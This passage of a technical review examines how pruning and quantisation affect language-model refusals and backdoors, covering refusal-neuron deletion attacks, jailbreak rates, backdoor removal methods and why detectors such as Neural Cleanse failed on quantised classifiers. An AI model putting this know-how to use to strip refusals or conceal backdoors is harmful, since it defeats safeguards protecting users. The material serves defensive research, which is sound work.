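The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, and fine-tuning on harmful examples restored most of their ability to write harmful answers. Pruning had evidently disrupted this ability without erasing the underlying knowledge.

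#### Pruning as a safety measure

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, turned a similar idea into a method for making models safer. They calculate two Wanda scores for each weight, one from the model's own unsafe replies and one from its safe replies, and rank the weights by

I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight with scores of 6 and 2 gets a ratio of about 3, while one with scores of 10 and 10 gets about 1, so the first is the better candidate for deletion even though it is less important overall. The method prunes one part of the model at a time and recalculates the scores after each step, until it has removed about 3% of the weights.

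The table shows the results for four Mistral models. A judge scored usefulness out of 10.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

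Unsafe replies became rare, but Mistral-7B refused twice as many harmless requests as before. The pruning had to be done in stages. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of the weights uniformly in a single pass, the model's usefulness score fell sharply to 2.70, and it still gave unsafe replies to 11.2% of the harmful requests.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers removed different weights. Hasan and colleagues and Si and colleagues tested the same version of Mistral-7B and used scores based on Wanda. Removing the weights that contributed least to general text did not improve the model's refusals, while removing those most active in unsafe replies almost eliminated such replies. One study tested the model with jailbreak templates and the other with a standard set of harmful requests, but the difference in results is too large for the prompts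 alone to explain.

The amount of pruning matters too. The 2:4 models that did badly in Hong and colleagues' tests had lost about eight times as many of their weights as the pruned Llama-2 Chat model that refused more jailbreaks. Raising the sparsity of that model's attention layers from 20% to 30% was enough to reverse its gain. Light pruning may mostly remove weights that contribute little to refusals, while heavier pruning has to remove more important ones, including some the model needs to understand the request.

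The remaining difficulty is how to count replies that neither refuse nor help. Suppose researchers send a model 100 harmful requests before and after pruning.

| Reply | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80 | 65 |
| Useful harmful answer | 20 | 10 |
| Unusable text | 0 | 25 |

A model might refuse 80% of harmful requests before pruning and give harmful replies to the other 20%. If pruning weakens both its refusals and its ability to do harm, it might then refuse 65%, give harmful replies to 10%, and give harmless replies to the remaining 25%. With a classifier that flags only harmful content, the attack success rate would fall from 20% to 10%. If every reply without a refusal counted as a success, the rate would rise from 20% to 35%. Xu and colleagues' toxicity scores have the first method's bias of overlooking lost refusals when the replies are harmless, and Wei and colleagues'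 attack success rates have the second's bias of counting those replies as successful attacks. Reporting refusals, harmful replies and harmless non-refusals separately would avoid both biases.

This evidence suggests that removing a small share of a chat model's weights by ordinary pruning may modestly increase or decrease refusals. Pruning 50% of the weights without retraining is likely to make a well-aligned model refuse less often, but it often damages general ability so badly that few people would want to use the model. The risk may be greater between these levels, where a pruned model is still useful enough to deploy. The main tests in these studies provide little evidence about that range, because Hong and colleagues pruned whole models by half and Hasan and colleagues mostly pruned attention layers, removing at most about a tenth of all the weights. Hasan and colleagues also pruned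 every layer, but only in Llama-2 Chat.

### Spreading refusal over more weights

If refusal depends too heavily on a few weights, training might spread it across more of them. Two teams tried this by switching off the neurons most closely linked to refusal while they trained the model to refuse, so that it had to learn to do so with its other neurons.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, switch off more of these neurons as training goes on and restore them all at the end. They tested the result with an attack that searches the newly trained model for neurons linked to refusal and deletes them in five rounds. The harm score in the table, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the worst result for each request over the five rounds, averaged over 313 requests. The jailbreak figures are averages over ten kinds of reworded request, with no neurons deleted.

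| Model | Harm score after targeted deletion | Jailbreak success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

The training did not include these jailbreaks, so the improvement against them suggests a general gain in robustness. The low rates of over-refusal are less certain because the researchers measured them on 100 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and trained the models on the other 150, which are very similar.

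In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained models on pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Each model was trained to refuse the harmful request with selected neurons switched off, and to answer the harmless one as the original model would. They tested ten models against a similar attack that chooses which neurons to target afresh after the retraining. Out of 313 requests, the attack drew 80 to 279 harmful replies from each original model, but 1 to 44 from each retrained one. In Llama-3-8B, the number fell from 261 to 1. The loss of capability varied, and was largest for Gemma-7B, whose mathematics score fell from 33.2% to 26.5%.

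Ying and colleagues also deleted increasing shares of the neurons in a retrained Llama-3.2-1B, starting with those most closely linked to refusal. The attack success rate stayed below 6% throughout. After they deleted 10% of the neurons, a second model judged every reply invalid, so the model had stopped writing usable text before it stopped refusing, which is safer than the reverse. However, the attacks in both studies delete neurons chosen for their link to refusal, whereas ordinary compression removes far more weights and chooses them by their effect on general text. Running Wanda on the retrained models would show whether the protection also holds under ordinary compression.

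## Whether compression removes backdoors

The argument that pruning can remove backdoors is based on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons in their road-sign detector became active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built a removal method on that finding in *Fine-Pruning*.

### Fine-Pruning

The method needs a set of clean inputs but no knowledge of the trigger:

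1. Run the clean inputs through the model and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on clean inputs.
3. Repeat until accuracy has dropped by a chosen amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where deleting a neuron has a large effect. The first deletions changed nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated those neurons. The next deletions removed neurons that were activated only by triggered inputs, and the attack success rate fell sharply. Further deletions lowered accuracy on clean inputs.

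The backdoor's success rate fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Structured pruning that removes 20% or even 50% of the neurons to save memory might therefore leave the backdoor working.

An attacker who expects pruning can avoid relying on dormant neurons, which is why the researchers added fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone leaves a dormant backdoor unchanged, because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input receives no update. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for three backdoors that use dormant neurons.

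| Task | Trigger | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Sunglasses | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | Noise pattern | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Road signs | Post-it note | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

With both steps, accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, and on road signs it rose. The road-sign backdoor appears harder to remove partly because any wrong label counted as a successful attack, whereas the other two attacks had to produce a particular label.

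### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Low activation is only a rough sign that a neuron serves a backdoor. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked instead for neurons that cause errors when someone disturbs them slightly. They changed the output of neuron k to

φ((1 + δₖ)wₖa + (1 + ξₖ)bₖ)

where a is the input to the neuron, wₖ its weights, bₖ its bias, and δₖ and ξₖ are small relative changes. They then searched for the changes, each between −ε and ε, that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored classifiers made more errors than a clean one under the same limit, and most of their wrong answers were the attacker's target category, although no image contained the trigger.

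For example, suppose a backdoor neuron has a weighted input of −1 and a bias of 0.8 on a clean image. The sum is −0.2, and the neuron outputs zero because it replaces negative numbers with zero. If ε is 0.4, the search can shrink the weighted input to −0.6 and raise the bias to 1.12. The sum becomes 0.52, and the neuron switches on without the trigger.

To decide which neurons to delete, the method gives each one a mask value, m, between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), and solves

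min_m [α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max_{δ,ξ} L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)]

Here L is the error on clean images, and ⊙ multiplies all the weights of a neuron by that neuron's value. The first term keeps the pruned model accurate, the second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance within the limit, and α balances the two. The second term favours deleting neurons that are easy to exploit.

All mask values start at 1. In each of 2,000 rounds, the software first adjusts δ and ξ to increase the error, then adjusts m to reduce the combined total. After the last round, it deletes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2. The main tests used α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4.

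The method needed only 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. This is enough because the method learns one mask value for each of the classifier's 4,810 neurons and does not change its 11 million weights. Wu and Wang also ran Fine-Pruning with the same 500 images. These are the attack success rates, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
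|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Random pattern blended into the image (Blend) | 100.0 | 65.4 | 0.5 |
| Different trigger for each image, one target | 98.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| Different trigger for each image, several targets | 92.9 | 32.4 | 0.9 |
| Poisoned images with correct labels (CLB) | 99.9 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 for Fine-Pruning. Plain fine-tuning at a high learning rate removed the backdoors almost as well but lowered accuracy by 7.0 points.

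Wu and Wang describe the method as insensitive to its settings, but their own results against the Blend attack varied widely with them. With ε at 0.1, the backdoor still worked on 65.2% of triggered images. With ε at 0.4, it worked on 0.5%, but this rose to 31.3% when the software used ten updates per round instead of one to search for the worst disturbance. Accuracy on clean images was between 93.4% and 94.3% in all three cases, and highest in the last. A defender who does not know the trigger sees only this accuracy, so could not tell which settings had failed. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a model with a known backdoor, which works if the unknown backdoor behaves similarly.

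### More attacks and larger datasets

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, ran 16 defences, including both pruning methods, against 12 attacks on four image datasets. One of their measures combines the two things a defender cares about:

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Adversarial Neuron Pruning's result against Blend in the table above would score 0.99.

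In this wider test, Adversarial Neuron Pruning did relatively well against all but a few attacks, whether the attacker had poisoned 0.1% or 10% of the training images. However, Wu and colleagues found that the settings of pruning methods, including this one, strongly affected both attack success and accuracy. Most defences handled BadNets easily but did poorly against Blend. Most also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, than on the three smaller datasets.

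Heavier poisoning sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove. After Fine-Pruning, the attack success rate tended to rise with the share of poisoned images and then drop sharply. The same pattern appeared in plain fine-tuning. When the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, the model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed its weights little. At 10% poisoning, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the weights much more. A test that uses only heavy poisoning can therefore make a removal method look better than it is.

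*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that narrow testing is common. About 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Fine-Pruning was the third most popular method for comparison.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, but none included Fine-Pruning or Adversarial Neuron Pruning, so the results are only indirect evidence about pruning. On ImageNet, only one of the tested methods kept accuracy high and attack success below 1%. It works on the training data before training begins, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. I-BAU and NAD, which repair finished models by further training, had cut attack success on smaller datasets but ruined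 accuracy on ImageNet. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings and say that tuning might have improved the results. When they repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences, so a single good result is weak evidence.

### Removing backdoors from language models

Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks whose neurons output exactly zero when inactive, and cautioned that Fine-Pruning might not suit other designs. In later work on language models, pruning helped less and had greater drawbacks.

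*ToxScreen* (2026) tested the idea that a backdoor occupies a smaller part of a language model than general ability does. One of its backdoors, which suppressed refusals, worked about 21% of the time before pruning. Removing half of the attention heads lowered the success rate to about 10%, removing half of the feed-forward layers lowered it to about 7%, and pruning half of the individual weights across the whole model lowered it to about 2%.

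Pruning lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 0.25. The unpruned models scored about 0.58. Structured pruning reduced this to between 0.43 and 0.45, which *ToxScreen* describes as about 75% of the original score, but the models had lost about 40% of their score above guessing. Pruning individual weights left a score of about 0.30, and a model that damaged may fail to carry out the backdoor because it can no longer do much of anything. Structured pruning cut the attack success of a second backdoor, which affected sentiment, from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge, so this backdoor was no easier to remove than general ability.

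These tests pruned individual weights chosen by magnitude or at random. Wanda might do better because it undervalues weights that matter only for rare inputs, so it would disconnect a neuron that only the trigger activates, much as Fine-Pruning does. Running Wanda on the same backdoored models would show whether this happens while the model is still useful.

The best pruning method may also depend on the trigger. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways of removing attention heads without knowing the trigger. Ranking heads by gradients worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure. Two other methods, one based on reinforcement learning and one on the model's uncertainty, did better when the trigger was a writing style. A defender who does not know the trigger therefore cannot tell which method to use.

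A more precise approach edits weights without deleting any. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a language model's backdoor can correspond to a single direction in its activations, as refusal does. The two directions were correlated, so removing the backdoor direction completely also made the model less safe. For example, if their cosine similarity is 0.5, removing the backdoor direction also removes 0.5² = 25% of a signal along the refusal direction.

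The method, NEEDLE, edits one layer at a time and preserves the part of the activations that controls refusal. Across two model families and six attacks, attacks succeeded less often after NEEDLE than after any other method compared, with little loss of ability or safety. Unlike Fine-Pruning, NEEDLE needs information about the trigger. Because the backdoor and refusal directions overlap, pruning the weights behind a backdoor could also weaken refusals.

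### Why rounding alone is unlikely to work

Liu and colleagues point out that adding enough noise to the weights would erase any backdoor, because it would amount to starting again from random weights. But that much noise would also erase everything else the model has learned. Rounding is a useful defence only if it disables the backdoor before it damages the model's ordinary abilities.

There is good reason to expect the opposite. Suppose a classifier chooses between two categories, and g is the margin by which the attacker's category leads on a triggered image. The usual training error for that image is

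log(1 + e^(−g))

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on a triggered image is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the margin by which the attacker's class outscores the other. The loss is 0.69 at g = 0, 0.13 at g = 2 and 0.002 at g = 6. Because it keeps falling after the model already gives the attacker's answer, training keeps widening the margin. If rounding adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 to the margin, a triggered image with a margin of 6 has about a 0.003% chance of changing class, compared with 16% for a clean image with a margin of 1.5.

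Triggered images are likely to have wider margins than clean ones because the backdoor is easy to learn. The classifier only has to link one pattern to one category, whereas recognising cats requires it to learn many different views of them. In most of the attacks Wu and colleagues examined, models learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones. BadNets was an exception, though its backdoor was fully effective by the end of training.

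Wu and colleagues also measured how sharply the error curves around the trained weights, using the Hessian matrix H. If rounding errors are independent and all weights share a step s, the average rise in error is about

Tr(H) · s² / 24

where Tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. This follows from the rounding variance of s²/12. For several attacks that use the same trigger in every image, the curvature was lower on triggered images than on clean ones, so rounding should harm ordinary accuracy first. For triggers that differ from image to image, the curvature on triggered images could be very high, and those backdoors may be more fragile. It was also high for BadNets.

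BadNets backdoors survived quantisation in the two image classifiers that Pandey and Ye tested. Attack success was 99.8% and 99.4% at 8 bits, and 91.0% and 99.3% at 4 bits. In the classifier where it fell to 91.0%, accuracy on clean images dropped from 90.8% to 52.7%, so quantisation harmed normal performance far more than it weakened the backdoor.

Quantising to 4 bits might still break a backdoor with narrow margins, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot check whether it did. Rounding can also activate a quantisation-conditioned backdoor.

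## Whether backdoor detectors fail on quantised models

Rounding a model's weights seems to leave most ordinary backdoors working, so anyone who deploys a quantised model from an unknown source needs another way to deal with them, such as a detector. Pandey and Ye concluded that 8-bit quantisation defeats all five defences they tested. A detector might fail because rounding blurs the signs of a backdoor, or because the software that runs quantised models doesn't support a calculation the detector needs. A software gap would be much easier to fix, because the same rounded weights can also run in ordinary software.

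### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors by measuring how small a patch can be and still move every image into a given category. Making an ordinary classifier label a photograph of a ship as a cat usually requires changing much of the image, but if the classifier has a backdoor, a few pixels in one corner can move any image into the attacker's category.

For each category k, it searches for the mask m and pattern δ that minimise

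Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ), k) + λ‖m ⊙ δ‖₁

The sum runs over a set of clean images x. L is the classification error, which is low when the model f assigns the patched image to category k. The norm ‖m ⊙ δ‖₁ measures the patch's size by adding up its absolute values, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so the search can strengthen or fade each pixel gradually.

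1. Paste a starting patch onto the clean images and run them through the model.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the total of a slight change to each value in the patch.
3. Adjust every value slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat. Pandey and Ye used 1,000 steps.
4. Record the norm of the final patch, then start again for the next category.
5. Flag the model if one category needed an unusually small patch.

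For the last step, the detector calculates an anomaly index for each category. In its usual form this is

|s_k − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where s_k is the norm for category k, and MAD (median absolute deviation) is the typical distance of the norms from their median. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. A category counts as suspicious if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2.

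In Pandey and Ye's full-precision classifier of small photographs, the attacker's category had a norm of 215.6, the median was 282.1 and the MAD was 15.4. The index was therefore 66.5 / (1.4826 × 15.4) ≈ 2.9, which is high enough to flag the model. But the search had found a patch that worked and was much larger than the real trigger, a white square of nine pixels with three colour values each. The real trigger has a norm of 27 if the values run from 0 to 1, or two to three times as much if the images are rescaled in the usual way. Detection depended on the larger patch's norm being 24% below the median.

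*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes an index above 2 as giving 95% confidence that a model has a backdoor. This overstates the confidence when there are many categories. If the norms in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, each category would have a 2.3% chance of being flagged. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21% with 10 categories and 63% with 43. False alarms seem to be rarer in practice. Ma and colleagues scanned nine full-precision models whose backdoors were dormant, and only one had an index above 2. Its index was 56.9, and the detector pointed to the wrong categories.

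### Detectors that need no gradients

Pandey and Ye also tested three detectors that only run inputs through the model and examine the results.

- Activation Clustering takes the activations just before the output layer for all the images in one category and splits them into two groups. If the category contains poisoned images, they tend to form a small separate group, because the model recognises them by the trigger and not by the object.
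- Spectral Signatures uses the same activations. It subtracts their average and finds the direction in which they vary most. Poisoned images tend to lie far out along that direction.
- STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each input with many random clean images and measures how much the model's answers vary. Answers for an ordinary photograph change from blend to blend, while a triggered image tends to stay in the attacker's category.

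STRIP measures the variation as entropy. With ten categories, the entropy is about 3.3 bits if the model spreads its probability evenly over them, and about 0.1 bits if it gives one category 99%.

The fifth defence, Fine-Pruning, is a repair method. Pandey and Ye turned it into a detector by flagging any model in which more than 0.1% of the neurons were inactive on clean images.

### Five defences at three precisions

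Pandey and Ye trained two ResNet-18 image classifiers, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 categories. Both had the white-square backdoor described earlier. They tested each classifier at full precision, after 8-bit quantisation and after simulated 4-bit quantisation. "Yes" in the table means that the defence flagged the model.

| Data | Precision | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | STRIP | Spectral Signatures | Fine-Pruning | Attack success |
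|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | Yes | No | No | No | No | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | No | No | No | No | No | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | No | No | No | No | No | 91.0% |
| GTSRB | 32-bit | Yes | No | No | No | No | 99.4% |
| GTSRB | 8-bit | No | No | No | No | No | 99.4% |
| GTSRB | 4-bit | Yes | No | No | No | No | 99.3% |

Detections fell from two out of ten at full precision to none at 8 bits, while the backdoors kept working. But four of the five defences had already missed both backdoors at full precision, so quantisation could not have made them any worse. The finding that 8-bit quantisation defeats detectors therefore rests on Neural Cleanse's results for two models.

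Pandey and Ye attribute the full-precision failures to standard settings that were not tuned to the attack. Their protocol may also be a cause, because it supplies every defence with clean images. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned images in the training data, so a clean set contains nothing for them to detect. For STRIP, Pandey and Ye flagged a model if more than 5% of held-out images had an entropy below the 5th percentile for clean images. If the held-out images are also clean, about 5% of them will fall below that line whether or not the model has a backdoor. If the experiments followed the protocol as written, the results are weak evidence of how well these three detectors work at any precision.

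The researchers suggest that quantisation compresses the activations that the clustering methods rely on and shifts the entropy values that STRIP relies on. Both effects are plausible, but the experiment could not test either because there were no successful detections that quantisation could have undone.

### Why the search may have failed at 8 bits

The norms that Neural Cleanse produced for the CIFAR-10 classifier are the best clue to what went wrong. Category 0 was the attacker's target.

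| Precision | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 | Median of all ten | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 215.6 | 296.5 | 275.9 | 282.1 | 15.4 |
| 8-bit | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 0.0 |
| 4-bit | 222.9 | 284.9 | 189.5 | 246.1 | 33.9 |

At 8 bits, every category had exactly the same norm. Pandey and Ye propose that rounding turns the smooth error surface into one with flat regions and jumps, so the search ends at the same poor solution for every category. They say this solution still moves images into the chosen category.

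This explanation has two problems. First, Neural Cleanse changes the image, not the weights, and a layer with rounded weights still responds smoothly to its input. If rounding changes a weight from 0.3347 to 0.33, the output rises by 0.33 instead of 0.3347 for each unit of input, but there is no flat region. Flat regions appear only if the software also rounds the activations. Second, if the ten patches were identical, they could not have worked as described, because a classifier cannot put the same patched image into ten different categories. Equal norms do not prove that the patches were identical, but pasting them onto test images would show whether they worked.

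#### What PyTorch converts

Pandey and Ye made their 8-bit models with PyTorch's dynamic quantisation function, which rounds weights in advance and activations while the model runs. According to PyTorch's *Quantization* documentation, this function converts linear layers but not convolutional ones. In the forum thread *Cannot quantize nn.Conv2d with dynamic Quantization*, the user babak_hss specified a convolutional layer for conversion, but it stayed in floating point. In another thread, *Dynamic quantize timm models*, a convolutional image model took up 23.74 MB both before and after conversion.

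ResNet-18 is almost entirely convolutional. Its only linear layer is the last, which turns 512 activations into one logit per category. For CIFAR-10, that layer has 512 × 10 = 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. The "8-bit" classifier was therefore probably the original with only that layer's weights rounded, about 0.05% of the total. For the traffic-sign classifier, the share would be about 0.2%.

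This would explain why accuracy and attack success both changed by less than 0.1 percentage points at 8 bits in both classifiers. It also makes the 8-bit figures weak evidence that backdoors survive 8-bit rounding, although the 4-bit figures do not have this problem. A distorted error surface is also less likely, because so little of the network had changed.

#### How one layer can block the search

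Although so few weights changed, converting the last layer could still stop Neural Cleanse from working. PyTorch's documentation says that "only the forward pass is supported for quantized operators". The forward pass calculates the model's answer from an image. Neural Cleanse also needs the backward pass, which calculates the gradient by working from the error back to the pixels. If h is the list of activations entering the last layer and z is the logits, the gradient is a product of three factors:

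∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂z) · (∂z/∂h) · (∂h/∂x)

The last layer supplies the middle factor. If the software does not calculate that factor, no information about the error reaches the pixels, even though every convolutional layer is intact.

The search could still run to the end without reporting a fault. The size penalty, λ‖m ⊙ δ‖₁, depends only on the patch, so its gradient does not pass through the model. Without the error term, each step would only shrink the patch, and it would do so in the same way for every category, because the category appears only in the error term. If all ten searches started from the same patch, they would end with the same norm, much smaller than that of a patch that has to change the model's answers. The 8-bit results match this closely. All ten norms are 27.9, a tenth of the full-precision median.

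Pandey and Ye made the simulated 4-bit models by rounding the weights in every convolutional and linear layer to 4 bits, then storing the rounded values as 32-bit numbers and doing the calculations in ordinary floating point. These models had far more rounding error than the 8-bit ones, but gradients could pass through them. The ten norms no longer matched, and Neural Cleanse flagged the traffic-sign model. If rounding had erased the signs of the backdoor at 8 bits, it should have done at least as much damage at 4.

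The traffic-sign result is uncertain because Pandey and Ye counted any flag on the model as a detection and did not measure false alarms on clean models. With 43 categories, a flag could have come from a category the attacker had not chosen. The different norms in the 4-bit CIFAR-10 model are stronger evidence that the search was working again.

Missing gradients are an inference from these numbers and PyTorch's documentation, since Pandey and Ye did not test for them. Running Neural Cleanse on a dequantised copy of the model would settle the question. This would involve converting the 8-bit weights back to 32-bit numbers without changing their values, confirming that the copy gives the same answers, and repeating the search. If the attacker's category stood out again, the gradients were the problem; otherwise, rounding had weakened the signal. As a further check, blocking the gradient at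 the last layer of the original model should reproduce the ten identical norms.

#### A different failure at 4 bits

Missing gradients cannot explain why Neural Cleanse failed on the 4-bit CIFAR-10 model. The anomaly index for the attacker's target category dropped from 2.9 to about 0.5, mainly because the median trigger norm across categories fell from 282.1 to 246.1 and the median absolute deviation more than doubled. The target category's own norm hardly changed, rising from 215.6 to 222.9. Category 2, which had no backdoor, needed a smaller trigger than the target category did.

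This looks like a real loss of signal. Rounding had greatly reduced the model's accuracy, and a classifier that badly damaged may need only a smaller change to an image to put it in a different category. The backdoor still made its target category easy to reach, but other categories had become easy to reach too. On traffic signs, where accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 95.6%, Neural Cleanse kept working. Pandey and Ye make the same connection between damage and detection. Few people would deploy the damaged CIFAR-10 model, so the detector's failure on it matters less than a failure at 8 bits would.

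### Detectors on other quantised models

The best independent evidence for missing gradients comes from *TRGE* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024). They found that quantisation did little to weaken backdoors but caused detectors that search for a trigger to fail, mainly, they argue, because rounding blocks the gradient. A rounded number stays constant until its input crosses a boundary and then jumps, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. This would be a problem in any model that rounds activations, even if the software supported the backward pass.

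Xie and colleagues then searched for triggers using an estimated gradient. Quantisation-aware training has the same problem, and a common solution is to treat rounding as if its output rose steadily with its input. With their estimate, they detected backdoors in quantised models trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. This supports the gradient explanation more strongly than the pattern in Pandey and Ye's norms does, because supplying a gradient restored detection. It also shows that enough of the signal survived rounding for a search to find it.

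Ma and colleagues tested detectors on nine classifiers quantised with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones and small devices. Unlike Pandey and Ye's 8-bit models, these had 8-bit weights and activations throughout. They contained backdoors that quantisation activates, with a white square of 6 × 6 pixels as the trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged four of the nine quantised models, although the paper's text and table disagree about which four. When it succeeded, the patch it found closely resembled the real trigger, so the search must have had usable gradients. Those gradients may have come from a floating-point emulator of the 8-bit models that the researchers had written for their attack.

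The five misses may not be due to quantisation, because Neural Cleanse also missed active backdoors at full precision. One of these was in a larger traffic-sign classifier, where the index was 1.24. Ma and colleagues blame the method's instability and say the method needs careful tuning for each model and trigger.

STRIP worked on their quantised models. It made 20 blended copies of each input, and triggered inputs again had much lower entropy than clean ones. Pandey and Ye's table does not contradict this result, because their version of STRIP found nothing at full precision or on quantised models.

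Two other detectors, ABS and MNTD, missed the backdoor after quantisation. ABS looks for single neurons that can force the model to output one category, and MNTD is a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models from their outputs. Ma and colleagues attribute MNTD's failure to a change of scale. MNTD is designed for logits that can take any value, but the quantised models produce whole numbers from −128 to 127. If that is the cause, multiplying these numbers by the quantisation step before passing them to MNTD might help by restoring the original range.

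Detection can depend more on the type of backdoor than on the model's precision. Ma and colleagues also tested a trigger that works only on images from particular categories, which violates Neural Cleanse's assumption that one patch works on every image. Neural Cleanse missed this backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, giving an anomaly index of 0.97 at full precision with the backdoor active and 0.96 in the 8-bit model. ABS and MNTD also missed it at both precisions.

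*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse easily detected most of its backdoored quantised models, while three other detectors did poorly. *Towards robustness evaluation of backdoor defense on quantized deep learning models* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) evaluated four defences and, according to Pandey and Ye, found degraded performance after quantisation. It shares several authors with the 2021 study by Ma and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

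Together with Xie and colleagues' results, these tests suggest that 8-bit quantisation does not hide backdoors from every detector. Neural Cleanse can work on an 8-bit model when gradients are available, though it is unreliable at any precision.

### Which copy to scan

Pandey and Ye advise developers to run detectors on the full-precision model, before quantising it. This is sensible for an ordinary backdoor, because the gradients are available, the detectors' default settings were designed for full-precision models, and rounding has not yet disturbed the signal. One scan also covers every later build of the same model, as long as the backdoor is already active in the full-precision version.

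The advice fails for a backdoor that is dormant until quantisation, because a detector has nothing to find in the original model. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend examining the quantised model. This agrees with Pandey and Ye's second recommendation, which is to test defences on the exact version that will be used.

Ma (2024), in *Towards Securing Quantized Deep Learning*, calls scanning builds "prohibitively expensive". Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every category, so at 1,000 steps each it needs 10,000 steps for CIFAR-10, 43,000 for the traffic signs and a million for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A publisher who releases ten builds would have to do this ten times. But a company that deploys a single build has only one to scan, and many people who download a build never have the original to scan instead.

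If missing gradients are the main obstacle, the user can scan a dequantised copy of the build instead. The copy has the same rounded weights, including any changes that activate a dormant backdoor, but it runs in ordinary software that can calculate gradients. It needs more memory, and it may leave out the rounding of activations, so a backdoor that depends on that rounding could disappear from the copy. Before relying on a scan, the user should check that the copy and the build agree on a set of test images. STRIP needs no gradients, so it can run on the deployed build.

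A scan that finds no backdoor is informative only if the detector was working. Ten identical norms, as in Pandey and Ye's 8-bit test, should count as a failed scan, not as evidence that the model is clean. A developer can check the procedure by planting a known backdoor in a similar model, quantising it the same way and confirming that the detector finds it. Also running the detector on a clean model would give some idea of how often it raises false alarms.

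Pandey and Ye, Xie and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues all tested image classifiers. Neural Cleanse does not carry over directly to chat models, because it searches for a backdoor trigger by changing pixel values in small steps, which is not possible with words. A chat model also chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens, so repeating the search for each one would take far longer than it does for an image classifier's 10 or 43 categories.

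## Why testing the original cannot certify the compressed copy

With a rounding step of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different original models therefore have the same quantised copy. These originals can behave differently, so testing one of them does not establish how the copy behaves.

Suppose a model has only four weights and refuses a harmful request when they add up to more than 1.25.

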